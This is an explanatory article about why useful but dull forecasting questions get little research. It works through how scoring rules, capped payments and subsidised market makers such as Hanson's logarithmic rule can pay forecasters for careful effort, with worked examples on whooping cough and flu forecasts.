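# Paying for careful effort on questions nobody finds interesting

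## Why some questions get little research, and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding the answer. Governments and companies use forecasts to plan, and gamblers bet on the answers. Some forecasts have much more research behind them than others. Some questions draw tens of thousands of people, while others that matter to hospitals or farmers draw almost nobody.

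Two questions from 2026 show the difference. The first was whether Spain or Argentina would win the football World Cup final. The second was how many cases of whooping cough (pertussis) the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would report for the year.

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events, opened its contract on the World Cup final on a Wednesday. By midday Friday, two days before kick-off, trading had passed $1.27 billion and the price implied a 61% chance that Spain would win, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *World Cup final is already the biggest ever prediction market*. Many people had already studied both teams for pleasure. Professional gamblers had a financial motive, because with that much money being traded, anyone with good reason to think Spain's chance was 65% could earn a lot by correcting the price.

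Good Judgment Open's *How many cumulative year-to-date US resident cases of pertussis* (2026) is a question about whooping cough on a website where volunteers state probabilities and compete on accuracy. The count for 2025 was 28,132. A hospital planning its vaccine orders or a state health department could use a good estimate for 2026. But the people likely to research it are a few epidemiologists and some hobbyists, and none of them stands to gain much. This is a neglected question, meaning one that few people look into even though the answer would be useful to someone.

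A question resolves when its answer becomes official, and a site can then score the forecasts or an exchange can pay the winners. The written rules determine what counts as the official answer. The whooping cough question, for example, resolves on the figure the CDC first reports for the week ending 2 January 2027, so later revisions don't change the result.

On Kalshi, a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* gives the example of a "yes" contract priced at 40 cents. The buyer receives $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and people read the price as a 40% probability. Kalshi's main rival is Polymarket, where traders pay in cryptocurrency. Entrants in a forecasting tournament don't have to buy anything. They state probabilities on many questions,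 and the organiser ranks the entrants by score.

### Scoring a forecast

In *How Can Donors Incentivize Good Predictions on Important but Unpopular Topics?*, MichaelDickens (2019) points out that paying people simply to make predictions gives them no reason to be accurate. Paying only for correct predictions is little better, because people who know nothing will guess if they lose nothing by being wrong.

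A proper scoring rule is a payment or score under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the 2026 whooping cough count will exceed 28,132, and says so. If it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The forecaster therefore expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

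Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score (lower is better). A forecaster who believes 70% but says 90% expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 for saying 70%. In general, someone who believes *p* and states *q* expects a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the penalty for misreporting and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The second term comes from the forecaster's uncertainty, which research may reduce but changing the stated probability can't.

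Squaring the gap is essential. Without it, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would score better by exaggerating.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and a perfect score is zero. The 70% forecast earns ln(0.7) = −0.36 if the event happens and ln(0.3) = −1.20 if it doesn't. The log score is also proper, but it treats confident mistakes far more harshly:

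| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Published scores come in several versions. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) sum the squared errors over every possible outcome, which makes the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast twice what it would be if only one outcome were counted. They also reverse the sign of the log score so that lower is better.

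Calibration measures only whether events happen as often as forecast. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If a tenth of the events in a set happen, someone who gives every event in the set a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which events are more likely.

### Taking part, trading, effort and accuracy

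Scores measure accuracy, but platforms usually advertise other figures, such as the number of users or the dollars traded. Neither of these measures effort, meaning the time people spend finding and weighing evidence, and no trading record shows it directly.

Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 active accounts for six weeks, all drawn from people who had traded on ten popular events. The median account made 46 trades, but 11% of accounts made 1,000 or more, so a count of trades mostly reflects a busy minority. That minority was not reliably right, as 33% of them lost more than $1,000 over the period and 27% made that much. Accounts that traded mainly on sports made a median of 69 trades, against 13 for politics. This gap is a poor measure of how much research each group did, because someone betting during a match can trade every few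 minutes, while someone betting on an election may read for a week and trade once.

Dollar volume also misleads. Pew's figures count each contract at the $1 it might pay, whatever the buyer paid for it. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* that on a record $3.01 billion day at Kalshi in September 2026, long-shot parlays (bets that win only if several things all happen) made up 38% of volume, or over $1.1 billion. The stakes on those parlays totaled just $4.1 million, roughly a third of a cent per dollar of volume.

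Trades or forecasts that carry little or no information about the answer are noise. Dudley and Magdaleno found a clear case in Polymarket's contracts on the cumulative rate of US flu hospitalisations, which can only rise. In the first market of 2026, prices implied a 7.84% probability that the rate would be below the figure already published. That probability fell to around 1% within three weeks but never reached zero. Dudley and Magdaleno rightly take this as a sign of inefficiency, but it is also a sign of missing effort. Betting against an impossible outcome at 99 cents earns only one cent, and hardly anyone will bother to do that in a tiny market.

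### Where the attention goes

Radde (2026) reports in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* that the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, and that sports accounted for most of the rise.

Little of this reaches questions outside a few popular subjects. In Asterisk (2026), Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, finds that sports account for roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume. Pew's figure is 80%, but its count goes back to July 2024, before Kalshi offered sports. Polymarket is only slightly more varied. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) trace its trades from January 2024 to March 2026 and find 39.5% of dollar volume in sports, 29.0% in politics and 23.9% in cryptocurrency, for a total of 92.4%. The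 next twelve subjects account for 6%.

The pattern is similar when counting markets instead of dollars. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) sorts about 1.01 million Polymarket markets by subject. Sports has 483,663, and another 301,304 are bets on whether a price will rise or fall, often within minutes. Science and technology, which also includes weather, health and AI, has 3,969, or about one in 250.

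Attention is uneven within politics too. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counts $8.5 billion of trading on the 2024 US elections, nearly $8 billion of it on the presidency. The 2026 midterms, which decided control of Congress, drew $2.7 billion. By then people had traded $3.1 billion on the 2028 presidential race.

Schwarz also went looking for markets that might inform a decision. Starting from about 194,000, Schwarz discarded whole categories such as sports and crypto, had software classify the rest, and ended with 6,797. The choice of what counts as useful is Schwarz's own, and others would draw the line elsewhere. Even in this selected group the typical market is small:

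| Market | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 US presidential race, by early November 2026 | $3.1 billion | Radde |
| World Cup final on Kalshi, two days before kick-off | $1.27 billion | Grigera Naón |
| Median market on a risk such as a military strike or bank failure | $82,000 | Asterisk |
| Average week of flu markets on Polymarket | $15,000–$25,000 | Dudley and Magdaleno |
| Median market on the economic effects of news, late 2025 | $13,000 | Asterisk |
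| Average weekly COVID market on Kalshi, from 2021 | $8,000 | Asterisk |

These sources count volume in different ways, so only the orders of magnitude bear comparison.

Some questions on sites without betting also get little attention. Metaculus' *How many New World Screwworm animal cases will be confirmed* is a serious matter for ranchers, because the larvae of this fly eat the flesh of living cattle. In early June 2026 it had one forecaster and no comments. It may have just opened, but the related questions beside it had only 6 to 60 forecasters.

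### Why a useful question stays neglected

The most obvious reason some questions get little research is that they are dull. Nobody follows whooping cough counts for fun, so they get none of the unpaid research that fans do on other subjects. Dull questions also attract few noise traders, who trade for amusement or by mistake and on average lose money to better-informed traders. Without those losses, a careful trader has little to win. Schwarz observes that a story must already be large before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful probability, which makes these markets better at monitoring known risks than at detecting new ones.

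Some questions get little research because they take too long to settle. MichaelDickens gives the example of how much money GiveWell, a charity evaluator, will direct to charities over the next five years. A forecaster who gets that right waits five years for the reward, and a trader's money is tied up until then. Even among the markets that Schwarz considers useful, most of the volume is on questions that resolve in under 90 days. Delay can't be the whole explanation, though, because people will wait for a question they enjoy, and they have already bet billions on 2028.

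A single hospital also has little reason to fund a forecast of whooping cough cases, because once someone publishes a good one, every hospital can read it free. Flu is an exception. The CDC runs a hub called FluSight, where research groups submit flu forecasts every week, and the research gets done. Measles has no comparable hub.

Another explanation, from Schwarz, is that the supposed beneficiaries may not want the forecasts. No hospital system or government body seems to have adopted Kalshi's COVID numbers, but this is weak evidence, since a market with $8,000 in it gave them little reason for trust. Metaculus provides stronger evidence. By Schwarz's account, it has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with minimal effect on institutions. Schwarz used to be its chief technology officer and has no obvious reason to play down its influence. So a sponsor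 should probably find out who will use an answer before paying for it.

Finally, some questions are hard to resolve. MichaelDickens would like to know what share of consumers would prefer cultured meat to conventional meat if the two cost the same. They don't yet cost the same, and no official body will publish the answer. The usual remedy is to ask about something measurable instead, but the answer may not tell people what they wanted to know. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI model resolve according to Arena, a ranking built from users' votes. That makes them easy to settle, but Schwarz doubts that anyone choosing a model would learn much from them.

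A thinly traded forecast isn't necessarily bad. Schwarz mentions a Kalshi market that gave a 3% chance to German COVID cases passing 35,000 in a week of December 2021, shortly before the Omicron variant arrived. Cases did pass 35,000, but events with a 3% chance should happen about one time in 33, so a single surprise can't show whether the forecast was poor or just unlucky.

Larger samples give mixed results. Mancino and colleagues rank Polymarket markets by volume, number of trades and number of traders, and check whether the price a week before resolution was within 25 percentage points of the outcome. It was in 363 of the 508 markets with less attention (71%) and in 152 of the 171 with the most (89%). Both figures probably overstate Polymarket's accuracy. Every market in the sample came from its 1,000 largest, so even the "low attention" group is heavily traded compared with flu markets.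 Also, a price between 25% and 75% fails the test whatever the outcome, so the test partly measures how easy the questions were.

The 16 weekly flu markets had far less money in them and scored in the bottom quarter of the forecasts submitted to FluSight. On both the Brier and log scores, the best combination of the markets and FluSight's pooled forecast gave the markets no weight. Low volume may be one reason, and Dudley and Magdaleno also point to the traders' limited knowledge of epidemiology and the short time each market ran. For measles, a standard statistical model using only past case counts beat the market in every month they studied. The traders could have used the same public counts, and the model takes minutes to fit.

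## What a payment must cover before research is worth doing

Suppose a sponsor pays for forecasts according to their scores. A forecaster would need three hours of research to answer a question well and could earn $50 an hour doing something else, so the research costs $150. The forecaster could also skip the research, give an honest guess and collect whatever it earns. Research is worth doing only if it raises the expected payment by at least $150.

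A fixed fee for taking part doesn't affect whether a forecaster does research, because the forecaster receives it either way. A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee research either. If a sponsor divides every payment under such a rule by a thousand, forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, but the payments will be too small to justify an afternoon of research. Liu and Saona (2026) point out in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that proper rules differ widely in how much they reward research, and that the reward may not make up for the effort.

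### Pricing three hours of work

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, and research is equally likely to move the forecast to 80% or to 20%.

Without research, the forecaster expects a log score of ln(0.5) = −0.693. After research, whichever way it comes out, the expected score is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.500. The gain is 0.193 points. To make that worth $150, the sponsor has to pay about $778 per point.

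The expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain of 0.09, so the sponsor has to pay about $1,667 per point.

The log score's lower price per point doesn't make it cheaper, because its points are bigger. This is easier to see if the sponsor pays for improvement over a forecast of 50%, so that someone who says 50% gets nothing. At $778 per log point, a forecaster who says 80% wins $366 if the event happens and loses $713 if it doesn't. At $1,667 per Brier point, the same forecaster wins $350 or loses $650, and the expected gain is $150 under either score.

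Those losses are a problem, because few sponsors could collect $650 from a volunteer. With the Brier score, the sponsor can avoid them by starting everyone at $1,667 and deducting $1,667 times the score, which never takes the payment below zero. But a forecaster who does no research and says 50% then collects $1,250, while one who does the work expects $1,400, so only $150 of that payment rewards the research. With the log score, no starting sum is large enough to rule out losses, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

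### Why unlikely events pay badly

Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and three hours of research would raise the forecast to 20% a quarter of the time and rule the event out the rest of the time. The log score gain is 0.073, so the payment must be about $2,040 per point to cover the research. The Brier score gain is only 0.0075, so the payment must be $20,000 per point.

A tournament that pays the same rate on every question will therefore get little research on the unlikely ones. At $1,667 per Brier point, the work that earned $150 on the 50% question earns $12.50 on this unlikely one, and at $778 per log point it earns $57.

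Research earns less on a question that starts at 5% than on one that starts at 50%, mainly because a 5% forecast is already close to the truth most of the time. Settling the 5% question completely would improve the expected Brier score by only 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for the 50% question. The log score would improve by 0.199 and 0.693, respectively. In the example, research earns less on the 5% question even though it removes 37% of the expected log penalty there, compared with 28% on the 50% question.

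The Brier score is harsher because the expected gain equals the average squared change in the forecast. Three times out of four, the forecast falls from 5% to zero, and the square of that change is only 0.0025.

None of this reflects how useful the answer is. Learning that an epidemic has a 20% chance instead of 5% could matter far more to a hospital than any change in the forecast on a question near 50%. Kalshi's 3% market on German COVID cases was one such low-probability question. A sponsor who wants research on these questions has to set a higher rate for them.

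### The best rule when payments have a cap

Sponsors usually can't charge forecasters for mistakes, and they have a limit on what they can pay. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) looked for the proper scoring rule that gives the largest reward for research when every payment must lie between zero and a cap. In their model, the forecaster either does all the research or none.

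The best payment rule lets the forecaster choose between two bets, at odds set by the forecast that everyone starts with. On the 50% question, picking the right side pays $500 and picking the wrong side pays nothing, so a guess earns $250 on average. After research, the forecaster is right 80% of the time and expects $400, so the research is worth $150.

On the 5% question, the forecaster chooses between a bet that pays $3,800 if the event happens and one that pays $200 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 5% chance expects $190 from either bet. Research raises the expected payment to $340. A quarter of the time, the forecaster learns that the chance is 20% and takes the first bet, which is then worth $760. Otherwise, the forecaster learns that the event won't happen and takes a certain $200.

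These are the smallest caps that will pay for the work. The table compares them with the rates above and adds a case in which the forecaster learns much less from the same three hours.

| What research does to the forecast | Log score, per point | Brier score, per point | Smallest cap under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% becomes 80% or 20% | $778 | $1,667 | $500 |
| 5% becomes 20% or 0% | $2,040 | $20,000 | $3,800 |
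| 50% becomes 55% or 45% | $30,000 | $60,000 | $3,000 |

For the Brier score, the rate per point is also the largest possible payment, so the last two columns can be compared directly. They differ most when research moves the forecast only a little. Li and colleagues show that if the best rule yields a gain of *g* for each dollar of the cap, the Brier score yields at least *g*². The first row reaches that minimum, with gains of 0.3 for the best rule and 0.09 for the Brier score.

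The two-bet rule pays the same for a forecast of 51% as for one of 80%, so the sponsor may learn only which side of the starting point the forecaster is on. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a stricter rule, such as the Brier score, fixes this with little loss.

The sponsor also has to know what the forecaster believes before doing the research. Suppose the bets are set for a starting forecast of 50%, but the forecaster already believes 70%, and research would change that to 80% or 60%. The forecaster will bet on "yes" in either case, and so has no reason to do the research. Smaller errors do less harm. Li and colleagues calculate that misjudging the starting forecast by one percentage point lowers the reward for research by at most 3% of the cap, which on the 50% question is up to $15 out of $150. The Brier score needs no starting forecast. It can be far worse than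 the best rule for a particular question, but no other rule that works without one can offer a much better guarantee.

### When the forecaster can keep digging

In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) consider a sponsor who knows only a range of things research might reveal and wants the scoring rule that works best in the worst case. If the range is a finite list, a computer can find that rule efficiently.

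Their limit applies to what an honest forecaster expects to receive, and individual payments can be negative. If the sponsor knows how research will affect the forecast on the 5% question, no payment need exceed $190. A forecaster who forecasts above 5% wins $190 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. One who forecasts below 5% wins $190 if it doesn't happen but owes $3,610 if it does. The sponsor pays less because the forecaster now carries the risk. Hardly anyone would enter a tournament on those terms, though traders on an exchange do put up money they may lose.

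Chen and Yu also study forecasters who can gather evidence indefinitely but learn less from each new piece. The two-bet rule works badly here because it rewards only research that might move the forecast across the starting point. The sponsor doesn't know where the forecast will be when the next piece of evidence becomes available, so the rule needs to reward small movements from any forecast. If the sponsor knows only that each piece has some minimum effect, the Brier score is best among smooth rules. If the forecaster is learning from repeated yes-or-no observations, the log score is best.

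Neyman (2024) works through this second situation in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads. Today the forecaster can flip it as often as they like, paying a fixed amount each time, and tomorrow the sponsor will flip it once and score the forecast. Neyman compares this to weather forecasting, where meteorologists run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run takes computing time.

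When flips are cheap, one more flip is worth roughly *x*(1 − *x*)*G*″(*x*)/2*n*², where *x* is the coin's chance of heads, *n* is the number of flips so far and *G*″ measures how sharply the expected payment curves at *x*. The forecaster stops when this falls below the price of a flip. For the log score, the terms in *x* cancel, so the forecaster makes the same number of flips whatever the coin's chance of heads, about 62 at $778 per point and 10 cents a flip. With the Brier score at $1,667 per point, the forecaster flips a fair coin about 65 times, but a coin that lands heads 5% of the time only about 28 times.

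Under any of these rules, a sponsor has to pay 16 times as much to halve the typical error. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, and the number of flips grows only with the square root of the payment.

The best rule depends on which errors the sponsor most wants to avoid. Neyman scales the rules so that a forecaster who knows the coin's bias exactly expects the same payment under each. If the sponsor wants to keep the average error or the average squared error low, a rule that penalizes confident mistakes even more heavily than the log score does is close to ideal. The log score is nearly the best for a sponsor who cares about the fourth power of the error, which gives large misses more weight. The Brier score is nearly the best only around the sixteenth power, when the sponsor cares about little except the very largest misses.

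### Several tasks and one budget

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the smallest budget that will pay for one task. If the work costs *c* and has a probability *p* of revealing the answer, the budget must be at least 2*c*/*p*. The formula assumes that yes and no start out equally likely, and that the worker learns either the answer or nothing.

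The budget must be at least 2*c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of the work and *p* is the probability that it finds the answer. The 2 is there because a worker who doesn't know the answer can still earn half the budget on average by picking a side, so knowing it is worth only the other half. If the work costs $150 and succeeds 60% of the time, the budget must be at least $500. The sponsor then pays $500 for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and $250 for "I couldn't find out", so a worker who found nothing has no reason to bluff.

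This is the same $500 as before, because the best rule depends only on how far the forecast moves on average. Work that moves it 50 points with probability 0.6 is equivalent to work that always moves it 30 points.

If a sponsor pays for many tasks separately, the total budget grows with the number of tasks. Suppose there are 40 searches, each costing $150 and having a 5% chance of settling its question. Each needs a budget of $6,000, for a total of $240,000. Only about two searches will succeed, so almost none of that money would go to successful searches. Hartline and colleagues show that a shared budget of $66,000 is enough. The worker starts with $33,000, gains $3,375 for each right answer and loses $3,375 for each wrong one, and the balance can't go below zero or above $66,000. Each search is then worth about $169 to the worker, and the balance is very unlikely to reach either limit.

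That is still a lot to pay for $6,000 of work, and a worker who does nothing keeps the $33,000. The numbers come from a proof by Hartline and colleagues that a simple rule works, and they weren't looking for the cheapest one. They also study a rule that pays the full amount only if the worker gets enough answers and makes no mistakes, which suits tasks where any answer is rare. They prove that, on a fixed budget, the better of the two rules achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible value, which is too weak a guarantee to give a sponsor much comfort.

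When one piece of work bears on many questions, the cap needed depends on how the sponsor scores the answers. Suppose someone reads a document to check for ten possible faults, each equally likely to be present or absent, and reading has a one-in-ten chance of settling each. If the sponsor scores all ten and averages the results, $150 of reading requires a cap of $3,000. Li and colleagues instead let the reader choose one fault to be scored on. Reading has a 65% chance of settling at least one of the ten, so a cap of about $460 is enough. But if each fault needed its own search, a reader paid this way would stop after settling one.

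### Research that takes weeks

An analyst who searches a company's accounts for signs of trouble has to decide each week whether to continue. The sponsor can't see whether the analyst is working or what the analyst has found. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, ask whether the sponsor can keep the analyst working by applying a fixed scoring rule to one report at the end.

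Finding nothing is also evidence, and it can remove the incentive to keep looking. Suppose the analyst started at 50% with the $500 bet described above. After some weeks without a discovery, the forecast has fallen to 20%, and another week might move it to 35% or 15%. The analyst would bet on "no" either way, so they stop looking. A sponsor could choose a fixed rule that also rewards movement around 20%, but that leaves less reward for the early weeks.

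A fixed rule can still do as well as any other if the forecast doesn't drift while the search is unsuccessful, if any discovery settles the question, or if discoveries can point in only one direction. When none of these conditions holds and the search is long enough, Li and Libgober identify cases in which a rule whose terms change over time can sustain more work than any fixed rule.

The payment available to an analyst who has still found nothing should stay level or fall over time. If it rises, the analyst can sit idle, wait for the better terms and then pretend to have searched.

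### Forecasters who dislike risk

So far the forecaster has cared only about the average payment. In work from November 2026, Liu and Saona consider forecasters who would accept a lower average payment in exchange for more certainty.

Such people may not even report honestly. Suppose the payment is $100 × (1 − the Brier score) and a forecaster believes an event is 75% likely. Reporting 75% earns $93.75 if the event happens and $43.75 if it doesn't, for an expected $81.25. Reporting 50% earns $75 either way, and a cautious enough forecaster will choose that. The sponsor, who sees only the 50%, could mistake this caution for a lack of knowledge.

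Caution has a less predictable effect on research. In one of Liu and Saona's examples, a forecaster wins a prize for picking the right side, and research raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%. A forecaster indifferent to risk will spend up to 25% of the prize on research. A moderately cautious one will spend up to 26.3%, presumably because research makes the result safer as well as better. With extreme caution the figure falls towards zero, because in the worst case the forecaster wins nothing with or without the research.

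Larger prizes may not solve this. If someone would accept a sure $38 in place of an even chance of $100, then by Liu and Saona's formula, research that moves a forecast from 50% to 80% or 20% is worth at most $92 to them, however high the sponsor sets the cap, so no scoring rule would persuade them to do the $150 of work. But the same formula implies that they would prefer a sure $70 to an even chance of $1 million. That is hard to believe, so the formula probably exaggerates the problem at high stakes.

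One remedy for dishonest reports is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Any forecaster who wants the prize then does best by telling the truth, however cautious they are. But they still have to spend three hours on research that only improves their chance of winning. In the 50% example with the Brier score, that chance would rise by nine percentage points, from 75% to 84%.

### What the models take for granted

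Even payment by lottery assumes that the prize is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) makes this assumption explicit and shows that, without it, any report between 0 and 100% is consistent with infinitely many combinations of beliefs and preferences. A rancher who would be short of money in a screwworm outbreak values a payment more if the outbreak happens, so he gains by overstating its probability. This problem may be common on neglected questions, since the few people who know the subject often have a stake in the outcome.

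The usual rules also assume that a forecaster has one exact probability in mind, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes. Someone new to an obscure subject might honestly say "somewhere between 5% and 30%", and has to turn that into a single number before the rules can apply.

A more serious assumption, at least for questions that few people have studied, is that forecasters know in advance how much research will teach them. How well the payment motivates them depends on how much they expect to learn. If three hours of research would move a forecast from 50% to 80% or 20%, but the forecaster expects it to reach only 55% or 45%, the sponsor has to offer a cap of $3,000 instead of $500. Overconfident people are similarly hard to motivate because they think they already know the answer.

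The calculations also leave out the effect of other forecasters. If someone has already published an 80% forecast, copying it may earn as much as doing the research. Many tournaments pay by rank, which changes the incentives too. Enjoyment is also left out, and forecasters who enjoy a subject may work for less than their time is worth.

Almost all of this is mathematics, with little evidence on how people respond. Hartline and colleagues say that researchers have never tried most of the payment schemes in their field on real participants, and they suggest starting in university courses. They say the work on the best capped rule began because the Brier score didn't give students enough reason to grade each other's work carefully.

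## How a subsidised market maker pays people who do research

In a prediction market, the $150 that would pay for three hours of research has to come from other traders, because every contract has a buyer and a seller, and one gains what the other loses. Suppose the price is 50 cents and research shows that the right probability is 80%. Each "yes" contract bought at 50 cents has an expected profit of 30 cents, so the researcher needs to buy 500 to make $150. Somebody has to sell those contracts for less than they are worth. Noise traders may do this by mistake, or a sponsor may do it deliberately.

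Other careful traders won't pay people to do research. If a market's price already reflected everything that anyone could find out, research would earn nothing, so nobody would do any, and the price would have no research to reflect. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described this paradox in 1980. Their solution is that prices stay wrong by just enough to reward the people who do research. That requires some trading unrelated to information, because otherwise everyone else could work out what the researchers know by watching the price.

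### Who would lose money on a dull question

In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish divide traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who try to profit from better analysis. Savers avoid prediction markets because shares tend to gain value over the years, while a prediction market only moves money between traders and takes a fee. Gamblers want excitement and a quick result. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match then in progress at a minor tournament in Naples.

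Without savers and gamblers, the sharps can trade only with each other, and each has to wonder what the other knows. Economists have proved that nobody trades in the extreme case where all traders are rational and all know that the others are, because a buyer would take an offer to sell as evidence that the price is too high.

Whitaker and Mazlish didn't expect prediction markets to grow much without subsidies. They were wrong, but much of the growth came from sports, which they had said attract gamblers. Their argument still applies to questions that don't attract gamblers, such as those about whooping cough.

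They suggest that a subsidy, meaning money a sponsor is prepared to lose, could replace the missing savers and gamblers. In *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman sees nothing odd in a government or foundation providing one, because the whole public can use a good forecast.

### Hanson's automatic market maker

A market maker is a person or program that always offers to buy and sell. In the 2000s the economist Robin Hanson designed an automatic one called the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program keeps count of the "yes" contracts it has sold, *y*, and the "no" contracts, *n*. From these it calculates a running total:

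*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trader pays the difference between the total after the trade and the total before it. At any moment, the price of a very small amount of "yes" is

*p* = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

This always lies between 0 and 1. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the market's liquidity, or how much people can trade before the price moves far.

Suppose *b* is $778, the rate per log point that made three hours of research worthwhile in the earlier calculation. Before anyone trades, *y* and *n* are zero, the price is 50% and the total is 778 × ln(2), or $539. A researcher who puts the probability at 80% buys "yes" until the price reaches 80 cents, because further contracts would cost more than the researcher thinks they are worth. That takes 778 × ln(4), or about 1,079 contracts. The total rises to 778 × ln(5), or $1,252, so the researcher pays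 the difference, $713.

If the event happens, the contracts pay $1,079 and the researcher makes $366. If it doesn't, the researcher loses the $713. A log score worth $778 per point gives the same gain and loss, so the expected profit is again about $150 if the 80% estimate is right.

A trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* makes *b* × ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. Either amount is *b* times the difference between the log scores of the new forecast and the old one. The rule therefore pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, and traders who make it worse can expect to lose money.

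The table shows three people trading one after another. The last column assumes that the right probability is 80%.

| Trader | Moves the price | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% to 65% | $204 | −$277 | $108 |
| Second | 65% to 60% | −$62 | $104 | −$29 |
| Third | 60% to 80% | $224 | −$539 | $71 |
| Total | 50% to 80% | $366 | −$713 | $150 |

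The second trader is a noise trader, whose expected loss of $29 goes to the third trader. The sponsor's expected cost is $150, the same as with one researcher. The sponsor pays only for the difference between the starting price and the final one, however many people trade.

If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most *b* × ln(2), or $539 in this example, which happens when traders push the price all the way to the right answer. The sponsor risks more on an unlikely event. On the question that started at 5%, where research could raise the forecast to 20% or rule the event out, *b* has to be about $2,040. The sponsor could then lose about $6,100 if the event happens, and at most $105 in the 95% of cases where it doesn't.

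### What is left for a second researcher

Once the first researcher has moved the price to 80%, a second who does the same work and also believes 80% has no profitable trade to make and has wasted $150 of time. If two people start at once and each has an even chance of finishing first, each can expect to make only $75. A sponsor who scored them separately would pay both, which costs more but doesn't discourage either from doing the research.

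A second researcher who finds independent evidence does better. Suppose this evidence is as reliable as the first researcher's. If it also favours "yes", the two findings together justify a forecast of 94%. If it favours "no", they cancel out and the forecast returns to 50%. Before starting, the second researcher can expect to make about $98 from the market, less than the $150 the research costs. To pay for both rounds of research, the sponsor needs to set *b* at about $1,186, which raises the sponsor's worst possible loss to $822.

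Researchers can expect to earn these amounts only if they have enough money to trade with. The first researcher has to put up $713 to make an expected $150, and has a one-in-five chance of losing the entire $713.

### Manifold's pool

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, uses a constant-product rule. A pool holds *Y* "yes" contracts and *N* "no" contracts, and the program keeps *Y* × *N* constant. The price of "yes" is *N*/(*Y* + *N*), so it rises as traders take "yes" contracts out.

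Suppose a sponsor puts the equivalent of $539 into the pool. One "yes" and one "no" together always pay $1, so this creates 539 of each. To raise the price from 50% to 80%, a trader pays another $539, which creates 539 more pairs. The program adds the new "no" contracts to the pool, which then holds 1,078 of them, and gives the trader 809 "yes" contracts, leaving about 270 in the pool. If 80% is right, the trader's expected profit is $108.

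Hanson's rule pays $150 for the same research and has the same worst loss of $539. With the constant-product rule, the sponsor needs a $750 pool to match it. The pool keeps more of its liquidity for prices near 0 and 100%. At 5%, traders have to buy about 60% more contracts than under Hanson's rule to move the price by a small amount, so a small correction there earns more, which makes the pool better suited to unlikely events. Manifold's version adds an exponent that lets a market open at a price other than 50% with equal numbers of both contracts.

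### Paying people to leave offers standing

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead. Traders post offers to buy or sell at prices they choose, and each offer stands until somebody accepts it or the trader withdraws it. To increase liquidity, the exchange or a sponsor pays people to keep offers in the book.

Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* gives each offer a score of ((*v* − *s*)/*v*)² per contract, where *s* is the offer's distance from the midpoint between the buying and selling prices and *v* is the largest distance that qualifies. If *v* is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent from the midpoint scores 0.44 per contract and one 2 cents away scores 0.11. Suppose two traders each offer to buy and sell 100 contracts, the first at 1 cent from the midpoint and the second at 2 cents. If nobody else takes part, the first trader gets $80 of a $100 daily reward and the second gets $20.

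Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*, due to end on 1 January 2027, sets a target of between 100 and 20,000 contracts for each side of the market. Offers at or better than a reference price get full credit, and those further away may get less. A trader who earns 20% of the score in a period with a $100 reward receives $16 if both sides reach the target 80% of the time.

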